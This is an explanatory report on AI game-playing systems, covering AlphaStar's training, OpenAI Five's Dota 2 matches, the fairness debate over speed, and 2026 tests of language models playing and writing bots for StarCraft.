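AlphaStar still had an advantage in precision. It received exact data about the units in view and gave orders without a mouse. In the recordings, the suspected AlphaStar accounts never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that human players rely on to select units quickly. Rock Paper Shotgun also pointed out that people waste actions by repeating commands, so AlphaStar could do more with the same number of actions.

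### Part of the skill, or a distraction from it?

Some people regard fast control as part of the intelligence that StarCraft tests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that people can click fast enough to control individual units if they know in advance where to click, but that they are slower in a real game because they have to work out what to do. The commenter compared this to speed chess against AlphaZero, where a person loses because the program finds better moves in the same time, and moving the pieces faster would not help.

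AlphaStar's games against MaNa partly support this view. To use a burst of actions well, AlphaStar had to recognise which battles were worth it and choose the right targets and abilities many times within a few seconds. Speed can also be valuable outside games. Canaan and colleagues cite the writer Haomiao Huang, who thought it was good that AlphaStar had found a strategy that made the most of its advantages, because DeepMind wanted methods that could solve real problems.

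Others see speed as a confound, a separate factor that could produce the same result as the ability under study. A program that controls its units well enough to beat an army twice the size of its own can scout badly, spend its money poorly, misread the opponent's plan and still win. Training may make this worse, because a program that already wins its battles gains little from learning better strategy. Korzekwa argued that everyone already knew computers were faster than people, so the interesting question was whether they could make better decisions.

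Which view is right depends on what the match is supposed to test. The commenter is right that choosing good actions quickly is an intellectual ability. But laboratories had chosen StarCraft mainly to test long-term planning, memory and adaptation to an opponent, and a program can be excellent at battles without being good at any of these. Superhuman control therefore confounds the test. It would matter much less to someone who wanted a program to run a fast-moving machine.

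The ladder games offer a rough test of how much AlphaStar depended on speed. Under the tighter limits, it still placed among the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so speed alone does not explain its strength. But DeepMind had also changed other things about AlphaStar since January, so the result does not show how much strength it lost by slowing down. Korzekwa also found recordings of suspected AlphaStar accounts in which the player walled itself into its own base or kept using a failing strategy, which skilled people almost never do.

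Korzekwa concluded more cautiously from AlphaStar's success that either AI can plan far ahead and balance competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities can be done well with little of either.

### Musk's challenge to League of Legends players

The argument about fairness resumed in November 2025, when Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, and the best human team in League of Legends. League of Legends is a team battle game similar to Dota 2. Each player controls one character, so it involves less economy and army management than an RTS game.

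Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that Musk set two conditions. Grok would have to watch the game through a real camera pointed at a monitor, seeing no more than a person with normal vision, and it could not react or click faster than an average human. AlphaStar's camera, by contrast, was a movable window onto the game's data.

These conditions are stricter than DeepMind's in one respect, because professional players are much faster than average. If Grok won under them, few people could attribute the win to its clicking speed. But a limit on the number of clicks does not limit their accuracy. The conditions also don't address communication within a team. If one model controlled all five characters, it could coordinate them without talking, an advantage that critics of OpenAI Five compared to telepathy.

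The South Korean team T1, which had won the League of Legends world championship three years in a row, replied "we are ready, R U?" Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, answered Musk with "let's discuss", according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best*. T1's star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said at a press conference on 18 December that AI might have beaten humans at chess but he believed his team could win, Outlook Respawn reported.

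The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that xAI expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that in November Musk was still predicting Grok 5 would overtake a rival model within months.

Musk's companies have meanwhile shown a different system playing a different game. In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla's game-playing software was learning League of Legends, but he shared no video or scores, according to BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk*. On 1 December Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, streamed a system called Groktimus playing Diablo IV for three hours (Imperatrice, 2026, *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*).

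Groktimus comes closer than AlphaStar to playing through a human interface. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said it takes video of the screen as input and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. A small, fast network handles the last five seconds of video, while a larger Grok model, which would be too slow to steer the character directly, makes the longer plans. These details come from *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. It also reported doubts among viewers, who pointed out that the key presses shown on the stream could not prove that the model had produced them.

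Even if it did, the stream is weak evidence of how Grok would do against T1. Groktimus fought monsters alongside three human players on the game's Hard setting, so it didn't have to anticipate a human opponent's plans.

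## What did AlphaStar and OpenAI Five achieve, and how?

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top tier of StarCraft II's ladder, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team game that grew out of RTS games. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human players, then trained in a league where some of its opponents existed only to expose its weaknesses. OpenAI Five learned without studying human games, but it played a reduced version of Dota 2 and left some decisions to scripts.

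### How AlphaStar builds a command

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes the ladder version of AlphaStar. This version receives an overview map and a list of all the units it can see, with their properties. For enemy units outside the camera's view, the list gives only the owner, type and position.

The network processes this list with a transformer, which relates every item to every other, so it can treat a soldier standing alone differently from one in a crowd. It then places information about the units at the matching points on the map. A memory component carries information from one step to the next, so the network can still use what it has observed about units that have since disappeared into the fog. To test the design, DeepMind trained several versions to imitate human players and had them play the "elite" built-in AI. The full network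 won 87% of its games, while a version without the transformer and the link to the map won 36%.

AlphaStar cannot list its roughly 10^26 possible commands, so it builds each one from several smaller choices. Each choice depends on the ones before it: what kind of order to give, which units should carry it out, where to aim it, and when to look at the game again. In simplified form, the probability of a whole command is

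P(what) × P(who | what) × P(where | what, who) × P(when | what, who, where),

where the bar means "given". Suppose the network gives attacking a probability of 0.2. Given an attack, it gives a certain group of marines 0.5, then a certain target 0.4, and then a certain delay 0.5. The complete command has a probability of 0.02, and the network never had to list the alternatives. Language models build sentences in the same way, one word at a time.

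AlphaStar chooses how long to wait before looking at the game again. The wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds, and if something unexpected happens in the meantime, such as an enemy attack, AlphaStar responds late.

### Learning from human games

AlphaStar's first training stage was imitation learning on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22% of the ladder. For each race, a network learned to predict every part of the player's next command.

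DeepMind also gave the network a short summary of the human player's strategy in that game, listing the first 20 units and buildings the player made and everything else that appeared later. This taught the network to play in many styles on request. The team left the summary blank in a tenth of cases, so the network also learned to play without one.

The team trained the network further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players, which raised its win rate against the elite built-in AI from 87% to 96% when both sides played Protoss. On the ladder, the imitation networks averaged a rating of 3,699, higher than 84% of players. Imitation alone brought AlphaStar only slightly above the weakest players in the main set of recordings, who had ratings of about 3,500.

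### Learning from wins and losses

In the second stage, AlphaStar played against other programs and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind did not discount this reward, so a win counted as much for a decision in the first minute as for one in the last. This keeps the reward signal from fading over a long game, but makes it very hard to tell which of several thousand commands mattered.

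During training, AlphaStar's value network, which estimates who is winning, was given information about the opponent's side of the map. If a hidden army meant the position was already lost, the network's estimate could reflect that, so training did not attribute the defeat to the next command. In a test against fixed opponents, programs trained this way won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for those trained without this information. AlphaStar does not use the value network in real matches, so it gains no forbidden information there.

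The other technique is the "upgoing policy update". To judge a decision, the training program follows the game forward until a later decision turns out worse than the value network expected, then uses the estimated result from that point. Suppose AlphaStar builds a second base in the fourth minute, plays well until the ninth, and then loses its army through a blunder. The decision to build the base gets credit for the strong position in the ninth minute and no blame for the blunder. Adding this technique raised the win rate in the same test from 73% to 82%.

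Exploration was a separate problem. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Trial and error therefore pushes it back to ground units, and it may never learn that aircraft could have been better. DeepMind dealt with this by keeping AlphaStar close to human play throughout training, penalising the network whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitation network. In some games the network also received a reward for following the opening of a randomly chosen human game.

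### The league

DeepMind found that training an agent against a pool of its earlier versions, as AlphaGo had done, was not enough for StarCraft. It added opponents trained to expose the agent's weaknesses rather than to beat everybody, and compared them to friends who help someone practise.

The league had three types of agent. All started from the imitation networks and regularly added frozen copies of themselves, called players, to a pool.

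| Type of agent | Number | Trains against | Starts again from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and all frozen players | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, or their earlier versions if it loses too often | Each time it adds a copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen players | With 25% probability each time it adds a copy |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Both exist to make the main agents learn to counter these strategies, so it does not matter if a strategy is easy to beat once an opponent has encountered it.

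Drawing frozen players at random would waste most games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar's training instead draws an opponent more often the more it wins. If the agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent receives a weight of

(1 − *x*)^*p*,

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. A second rule, with weights of *x*(1 − *x*), favours opponents of about the agent's own strength, and DeepMind used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. The table shows an invented case with four opponents.

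| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal draw | Hardest first, *p* = 1 | Hardest first, *p* = 2 | Closest match first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The hardest-first rule matters most when an effective trick is rare. If opponents were drawn with equal probability from hundreds of players, a main agent would meet the one using the trick so seldom that it could ignore the losses. Under the rule, the agent keeps facing that player until it learns to counter the trick.

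Main agents played about half their games under this rule and 35% against current main agents. They played the rest against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. If there were none of either, they used those games for more self-play. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 agents in training had 16,000 matches running at once.

DeepMind later searched the league's Protoss players for cycles of three, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. It found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Newer main agents also consistently beat older ones, so they were improving rather than cycling through strategies, even as the exploiters kept finding one-sided strategies.

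### What each part contributed

DeepMind measured how much these parts contributed by training versions of AlphaStar without them. To save computing power, it used one map, only Protoss, and short runs that the full system could have completed in a few days. On the Elo scale below, a program that never acts scores 0.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
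| Easiest built-in AI | 418 |
| Elite built-in AI | 603 |
| Imitation learning alone | 936 |
| Human data and reinforcement learning, main agents only | 1,540 |
| The same with both types of exploiter | 1,824 |

Human data made by far the largest difference. Trained without it, AlphaStar was weaker than the easiest built-in AI, much like DeepMind's first StarCraft II networks in 2017. Longer training might have helped, but DeepMind thought a program had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without human examples in a game with so many possible commands.

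The exploiters added 284 points. A separate comparison, without exploiters, tested how to choose opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a program almost as strong on average as the one trained with the mixed method, but the self-play program lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. The mixture's main benefit was therefore to keep the program from forgetting how to beat old strategies, which matters because human opponents are free to try them.

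The team also varied AlphaStar's speed limit. Removing the limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392, which surprised them. They suggested that a faster program spends its training perfecting battles and learns fewer strategies. The result supports the worry that superhuman control can hinder learning to plan, at least in training runs this short.

### The ladder test

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on the European ladder after imitation learning, after 27 days in the league, and after all 44 days. It played 360 games in total, divided equally among the three races. The ladder's matchmaking system picked the opponents, whose identities were hidden from AlphaStar. It had trained on four of the seven maps then in use and played only on those.

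These were the results of the last 90 games:

| Race | Games won | Rating | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, and on average AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players. About 60 players still ranked above it when it played Protoss, and more than 200 when it played Zerg. The professional TLO's rating, calculated the same way, was 6,334, slightly higher than AlphaStar's best. AlphaStar had therefore reached professional level, but the test did not show that it could beat the world's strongest players, as AlphaGo had done in Go.

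The test also provides little evidence of how AlphaStar would do in a long series against one person, because most of its opponents played it only once and did not recognize its account name. The Nature paper acknowledges that these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games.

Professional players praised AlphaStar's judgement but also saw weaknesses. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, said it had a good sense of when to fight and when to retreat, but found that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised the team, called its style "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game human professionals had explored. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

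One weakness was poor adaptation to unusual situations, as in the suspected AlphaStar games where the player stuck with a failing plan. AlphaStar's network does not change during a match, so it can respond well only to situations that resemble those from training. DeepMind tested AlphaStar against 17 unusual strategies that the league had not trained on directly, such as an early attack with defensive cannons, and its results improved steadily. But DeepMind's own programs carried out those strategies, and people can invent others.

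AlphaStar's results are stronger on some of the four difficulties that had drawn laboratories to StarCraft than on others. They are strongest on hidden information, since AlphaStar played every ladder game with the fog of war and a limited camera view. AlphaStar also showed that a program can carry out a long plan, over thousands of steps, without looking ahead; *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that it used no search. It is much less clear that AlphaStar could have devised such plans, because it learned its openings from people. The ladder speed limits removed much of its advantage in control, but not its precision. Training in the league made AlphaStar hard to surprise, but the test did not require it to model an opponent by learning that person's habits.

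### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

Dota 2 descends from a fan-made modification of Warcraft III, an RTS game by Blizzard. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls a single hero with special abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base in a constant stream. Players earn gold to buy items that strengthen their heroes, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. The game keeps the fog of war and the long matches of an RTS game, but players do not build an economy or command an army.

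OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, each controlling one hero. The network had a large memory component, received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, and chose an action 7.5 times a second. The copies could not send each other messages, but they received almost the same information because teammates in Dota 2 share vision. A setting called "team spirit" controlled how much weight the team's rewards had relative to each copy's own, and OpenAI raised it during training.

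OpenAI Five learned entirely by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Berner and colleagues trained it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2, played over the ten months to April 2019. Each update used one to three million game steps and up to 1,536 graphics processors.

During those months, Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game and OpenAI kept changing the network. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive. The team developed a procedure it called surgery, which enlarged the network or gave it new inputs without initially changing how it played, so that training could continue. The team used it more than twenty times. Afterwards it trained a new network from scratch on the final setup. This took about a fifth of the computing power, and the new network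 won more than 98% of its games against the original, so surgery had saved time but left the program weaker than it could have been.

When OpenAI (2019) announced the result, it wrote that it had expected to need new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of a program sets goals for another, but had needed scale instead. An earlier version had lost two matches to professional teams in August 2018 at The International, Dota 2's world championship. OpenAI attributed the later wins mainly to eight times as much training.

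Scale is only part of the explanation, because OpenAI also made the problem easier. It trained the program on 17 of the game's 117 heroes, removed items that let a player control several units at once, and used scripts to decide which items to buy and which abilities to learn. It also gave the program intermediate rewards. AlphaStar had none of these aids and chose from far more commands at each step, which probably explains why it needed human games and OpenAI Five did not.

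The small pool of heroes also simplified the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before a match. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million possible pairs of teams, compared with about 2 × 10^16 with all 117. OpenAI had the network estimate the winner for each of the 4.9 million pairs in advance, then chose each hero assuming the opponent would make the best reply. OpenAI had tried to train with 25 heroes, but the program was not learning the new ones fast enough to reach professional level in time.

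### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, 2–0 in a best-of-three match in front of an audience. OpenAI also revealed that the system had beaten three other professional teams in private, each by 2–0.

Irpan (2019), an AI researcher writing the day after the match, pointed out that one ranking placed OG only eleventh in the world at the time. Irpan did not think this mattered much, since the program had beaten several professional teams and could have trained for longer. The restrictions disappointed Irpan more, because strategies learned with 17 heroes may not work in the full game. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, thought his team would win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably by the end of fifty.

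Berner and colleagues also examined whether the program planned its attacks or took opportunities as they arose. They trained small networks to read its memory and predict which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy. In the first game against OG, the predictions for one tower rose as two heroes approached it, then fell to zero when the human players chased them away. The memory therefore held information about what the heroes were likely to do next. This is some evidence of planning, but a program that only reacted to nearby enemies might produce a similar pattern over such a short time.

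### What the winning teams did

From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. These wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before the main game had begun. Without those, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99%.

In public matches against OpenAI Five, people needed 459 games to get their first win, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 won at least once, and one team won ten games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how that team did it. Its players avoided large fights and attacked along separate paths. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach their base, because buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are near. They also used invisibility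 to escape or to attack buildings and slip away, and bought items that damage buildings so they could quickly destroy the Ancient, which OpenAI Five was slow to defend.

Berner and colleagues had noticed that the program relied heavily on large group battles, which it usually won. The team's strategy exploited this by denying it those battles. Human players who realised this could have adjusted after a game or two, but OpenAI had switched off the program's learning for the event, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports, so the same plan worked every time.

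Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, emphasised that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats scripted bots. The results support this, since few teams won and even fewer won repeatedly. They also support N0tail's prediction that good players with enough practice could find a reliable way to win. The event lasted only four days, so players might have found more with more time.

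The public games are therefore better evidence on modelling the opponent, and they show that the program had a strong general style but could not adjust to a particular team. The wins over professionals are more relevant to long-term planning and hidden information, although scripts made some of the longer-term decisions about spending. Unit control mattered less than in StarCraft because each copy of the program controlled only one hero. The program also had to coordinate a team, which a StarCraft duel does not require.

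### Later full-game agents

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition after the match. Other groups tried to reproduce AlphaStar with less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) presented a Zerg agent that kept AlphaStar's imitation learning and league but used a smaller network, new types of league agent and hand-written rules to guide its choice of strategy. It needed far less computing power than AlphaStar, though still thousands of processors. Its developers could not place it on the official ladder without Blizzard's permission, so they tested it against individual Master and Grandmaster players, which makes its strength hard to compare with AlphaStar's.

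Two other agents, SCC (StarCraft Commander) and ROA-Star, also used league training and reportedly beat professionals with much less computing power than AlphaStar. ROA-Star is more relevant to opponent modelling because it tries to infer the opponent's strategy during the game and adjusts its own play. AlphaStar had no separate mechanism for this. Neither agent repeated AlphaStar's anonymous ladder test, so their results come from smaller sets of games against selected players.

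AlphaStar remains the standard reference. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents it as the milestone for StarCraft II, and Plaat, writing in 2026, names no later StarCraft system. No clearly stronger agent for the full game appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The reason may be a lack of attempts more than any limit of the methods, since DeepMind has moved on to agents that can play many different games.

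Individuals can now train agents to play full RTS games, at least against scripted opponents. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, October 2026) describes a hobby project by the developer ToraxXx. The agent won 90% of its games against Warcraft III's "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects double income. During training, the software kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half its games and always had something to learn.

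The agent's victories show how few resources such training now takes, but they don't show that the agent plays near AlphaStar's level. AlphaStar's imitation network won 96% of its Protoss games against StarCraft II's elite built-in AI, yet about one in six people on the ladder were still stronger. Warcraft III's built-in AI has larger advantages, but it follows a script, so an agent can learn to beat it without having to anticipate a person's moves.

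## How well do today's general-purpose models play?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could each play only the game they had trained on. Since 2023, researchers have also tested language models on RTS games. Language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn mainly from text and code and can attempt almost any task described in words. A model can play live by reading reports of the match and giving commands, or it can write a bot beforehand that plays without the model's help.

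By autumn 2026 the best models could beat StarCraft II's built-in AI by either method, and they did better by writing bots. No test so far has shown them to be near AlphaStar's level.

### Describing the match in words

Much of the work on live play builds on TextStarCraft II, an interface that Weiyu Ma and others released in 2023. It describes the state of a StarCraft II match in text, and the model replies with general commands, such as training a soldier or attacking, which ordinary code turns into detailed orders. A method called Chain of Summarization condenses recent events so the model does not have to read the whole match history before each decision.

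The models played against the game's built-in AI, which has ten difficulty levels and cheats at the top three. GPT-4 Turbo won 60% of its games at level 5, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo won 8% at level 6.

In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) improved on these results with EpicStar, which adds a memory of 4,592 moments from five games that a scripted bot won against levels 6 and 7. During a match, EpicStar finds the stored moments most like the current one and either repeats what the bot did or prompts the language model for new ideas. Wu and Hu posted the paper in August 2026, but they had presented the work at a 2025 workshop and tested only OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

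EpicStar won 75% of its games at level 5 with GPT-4 Turbo, but at most 30% at level 6, with GPT-4o mini. When the researchers switched off the step in which the model suggests new actions, EpicStar still won 60% at level 5, so much of its success there came from copying a scripted bot's winning games. The model's suggestions mattered more at level 6, where the win rate fell to 17.5% without them.

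### Looking five seconds ahead

AlphaGo could simulate the consequences of a move before playing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, gave language models a rough substitute called StarWM. The language model proposes a command, StarWM predicts what the player will see five seconds later, and the language model keeps or changes its command. In one example, the language model proposed building a supply depot, which raises the limit on army size. The player was still well below the limit, and StarWM predicted that building the depot would leave only 50 minerals, so the language model trained a worker instead.

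StarWM is a small language model that the researchers trained on about 50,000 short stretches of games played by a scripted bot. The table shows its effect on Qwen3-32B, a larger model, over 20 games at each level.

| Built-in AI | Qwen3-32B alone | With StarWM |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Level 6 | 25% | 40% |
| Level 7 | 20% | 50% |

Some of the improvement may come from letting the model reconsider its commands. The researchers tested this at level 7 with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. It won none of 20 games on its own, one when it reconsidered each command, two when an untrained model made the predictions, and four with StarWM. These numbers are too small to separate the effects with confidence, but reconsidering alone cut the time the player spent stuck at the supply limit from 59% to 9%.

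StarWM predicted the player's own side much better than the enemy's. Its error for the positions of the player's units and buildings was less than half that of a forecast in which nothing changes. For the enemy, it did slightly worse than that forecast. One reason is that StarWM's input covers only the present moment, which gives little information about what the fog of war hides. Adding earlier moments to the input helped only slightly.

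The game also paused while the models made decisions. Qwen3-8B took about 12 seconds per decision, so in a real-time match the five-second forecast would be out of date before the model could use it. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier language-model agents for StarCraft II typically paused the game too.

### A fast model and a slow one

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept full matches running in real time by dividing the work between two models. JEV, a fast model from TypeSafe AI, chose each command from a numbered list, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 28 seconds, which was too slow for choosing commands, so it wrote a plan about once a minute, with targets for workers and bases, purchases to save for, and conditions for attacking and retreating.

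Ordinary code kept JEV to the plan. When GPT-6's plan was to save for a second base, for instance, the code could remove less important purchases from JEV's list. The code also positioned buildings and gave units their detailed orders.

JEV played badly without a planner. In its only full game alone, against level 2, it had not won by the 20-minute limit. It trained 68 workers but never built a second base. That costs 400 minerals, but JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 at once. The software listed only purchases the player could afford, so a second base never appeared as an option. JEV also reversed five attacks within two seconds of ordering them.

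With GPT-6 planning, the system won all four of its games against levels that do not cheat:

| Built-in AI | Result | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | Win | 13:28 |
| Level 6 | Win | 10:49 |
| Level 7, first game | Win | 12:48 |
| Level 7, second game | Win | 15:55 |
| Level 8, which has an unfair view of the map | Loss | 10:14 |

A minute and a half into the first level 7 game, GPT-6 planned to build a second base once there were around 19 workers. The player had 400 minerals by 2:56, and JEV ordered the base less than a second later. At 7:32, GPT-6 decided to attack, and 24 units received their orders within a second.

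At level 8, the system fell behind early and never attacked. After five minutes, it had spent 900 resources on its army, while the opponent had spent 1,525.

The four winning games cost an average of $3.71 each in model use, of which GPT-6 accounted for $3.56.

Four wins are encouraging but prove little about reliability, since a system that wins half its games would win four in a row one time in 16. Every game was Protoss against Zerg on the same map, with a non-standard number of starting workers. When the researchers added GPT-6, they also improved the list of commands and how the software carried them out, and they did not run a controlled test of the planner alone. The games therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from planning. Planning plausibly helped, though, given that JEV was recorded failing to save for a base.

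The system was much weaker in small battles. It won 7 of 105, compared with 3 for JEV alone, though it destroyed an average of 38% of enemy units, compared with JEV's 17%. Slow responses cannot explain the losses, because the game waited for every decision in these battles. The system made basic mistakes. In 930 cases, a unit with an enemy close by could have moved further away while its weapon reloaded, but it did so in only 63 and kept attacking in 794. Healers also often tried to treat a soldier that another healer was already treating.

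### Models against each other

Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* tested models by having them play the first StarCraft live against one another. Each of the 19 entrants, some of which were the same model with different amounts of thinking, played every other entrant once, for a total of 171 matches. OpenAI's Astra, at its highest thinking setting, won all 18 of its games. It averaged 12.6 actions per minute, compared with 277 for the version of AlphaStar that beat MaNa, and cost $10.54 a game.

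Even so, Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level, and that a beginner using an early attack with defensive cannons would have won every game. The models had trouble acting quickly enough. OpenAI's models often sent a single worker to harass the enemy base, which worked surprisingly well because the other model would spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. In one 43-minute match, xAI's Grok 4.6 gave only six batches of commands and never built a combat unit.

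OpenAI's models often divided the work among several copies of themselves, with one managing the economy and another the army. The copies communicated too little, and the one managing the army often sent each new soldier to attack alone while the others were preparing for a larger force.

### People on the same interface

A model might lose because of a clumsy interface rather than bad planning. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by having people use the same interface. The tests used Beyond All Reason, a free RTS game with larger armies and maps than StarCraft II. The models were vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model received a small map, several views of the battlefield and a written summary, and usually gave new orders once every minute of game time. The game paused while the model generated its orders, and ordinary code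 handled aiming and finding paths.

The best of the eight models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, won all of its duels against the easiest of three built-in opponents, 43% against the middle one and 30% against the hardest. People won every duel. Gemini did worse in a free-for-all with three opponents, where it won 20%, 7% and 0% of games, from the easiest opponents to the hardest, while people won 100%, 100% and 70%.

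Kim and colleagues also made five smaller tasks that each emphasise one skill. These are the win rates at the hardest level:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Meet production targets in time | 23% | 60% |
| Defend several places at once | 37% | 60% |
| Scout and destroy a fortified base | 40% | 70% |
| Fight alongside an ally | 13% | 70% |
| Prepare for attacks announced in advance | 13% | 60% |

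People played each task only ten times, so the human figures are rough. But the overall gap is too large and consistent to be chance, and the human results show that the interface didn't make winning impossible. Slow thinking doesn't explain the gap either, because the game paused. The main limitation is that the comparison includes no Claude or GPT-6 model, so it probably understates what the strongest models of late 2026 could do.

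Software support made a large difference here too. Gemini's 43% win rate depended on software that let it command groups of units and give them conditional orders in advance. Without the group commands, it won only 7% of its games.

### Writing the bot beforehand

A model that writes a bot can take as long as it needs to make a decision, because the bot carries it out at full speed. In an earlier contest, LLM Skirmish, models wrote JavaScript programs that fought each other in a simpler strategy game. Huang and Xiao (2026) tried this approach in StarCraft II in *Compiled Agency*.

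Huang and Xiao gave each model a description of the game, access to its basic commands and an empty file. The model had to write the whole bot in one session without human help or an example bot. It had no deadline and no limit on the number of experiments it could run. The researchers then tested the finished bot in 16 games on maps and starting conditions the model had not seen.

The table shows results against two opponents. "Elite" appears to be level 7 in the other studies, and "Cheater: Insane" is the highest level.

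| Model | Opponent | Games won out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Elite | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Elite | about 9 on average |
| GPT-6 Astra | Elite | 12, 16 and 16 in three sessions |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cheater: Insane | 0 in every session |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cheater: Insane | 16, 5 and 12 in three sessions |

GPT-6 Astra also planned for JEV-Star, which lost its one game against the weakest cheating level. The bots Astra wrote won 33 of 48 games against the strongest cheating level. The two tests used different maps and conditions, and one loss is very little evidence, but the difference suggests that the model's knowledge is more useful when it can be turned into a program and tested before the match.

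In one session, a model's bot won a game but used 98% of the time allowed. The model ran the match again with extra logging and found that the army had orders to attack but no enemy buildings in its memory, so it was wandering around. The model added a routine that sent several squads to search the whole map. The bot then won the same match in a third of the time, and the final version won 14 of its 16 test games.

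The models were less careful about checking their final work. One Astra session produced a version that scored 16 out of 16 after about 12 minutes, but finished with one that scored 12. A bot's performance could also depend heavily on which opponent the model had practised against. The bots Astra developed against Elite won at most one of six games against Cheater: Insane, while the best bot it developed against Cheater: Insane won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels.

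### An hour to write a StarCraft bot

The built-in AI is a much easier opponent than the best bots people have written. StarSkirmish, a test by Kai McPheeters, uses both simple demonstration bots and serious contest entries written by people as opponents. Each model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss in the first StarCraft. The model starts from a bot that can only gather minerals, and can play practice games and read reports on them. Version 0.2 also supplied software for analysing maps and predicting the outcome of fights.

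The first version of *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 26 September, compared ten models, using five bots from each. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first place. That version rated the bots on games against each other as well as against human-written bots, so a model's rating depended partly on which other models took part.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) replaced this with a simple win rate against 13 fixed opponents: ten competitive bots and three demonstration bots. Nine models took part, each using its own company's programming tool. GPT-6 Astra was clearly first, and GPT-6.1 Sol was second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39 out of 100. This version, from 15 October, appears to be the latest, so the ranking leaves out models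 released since.

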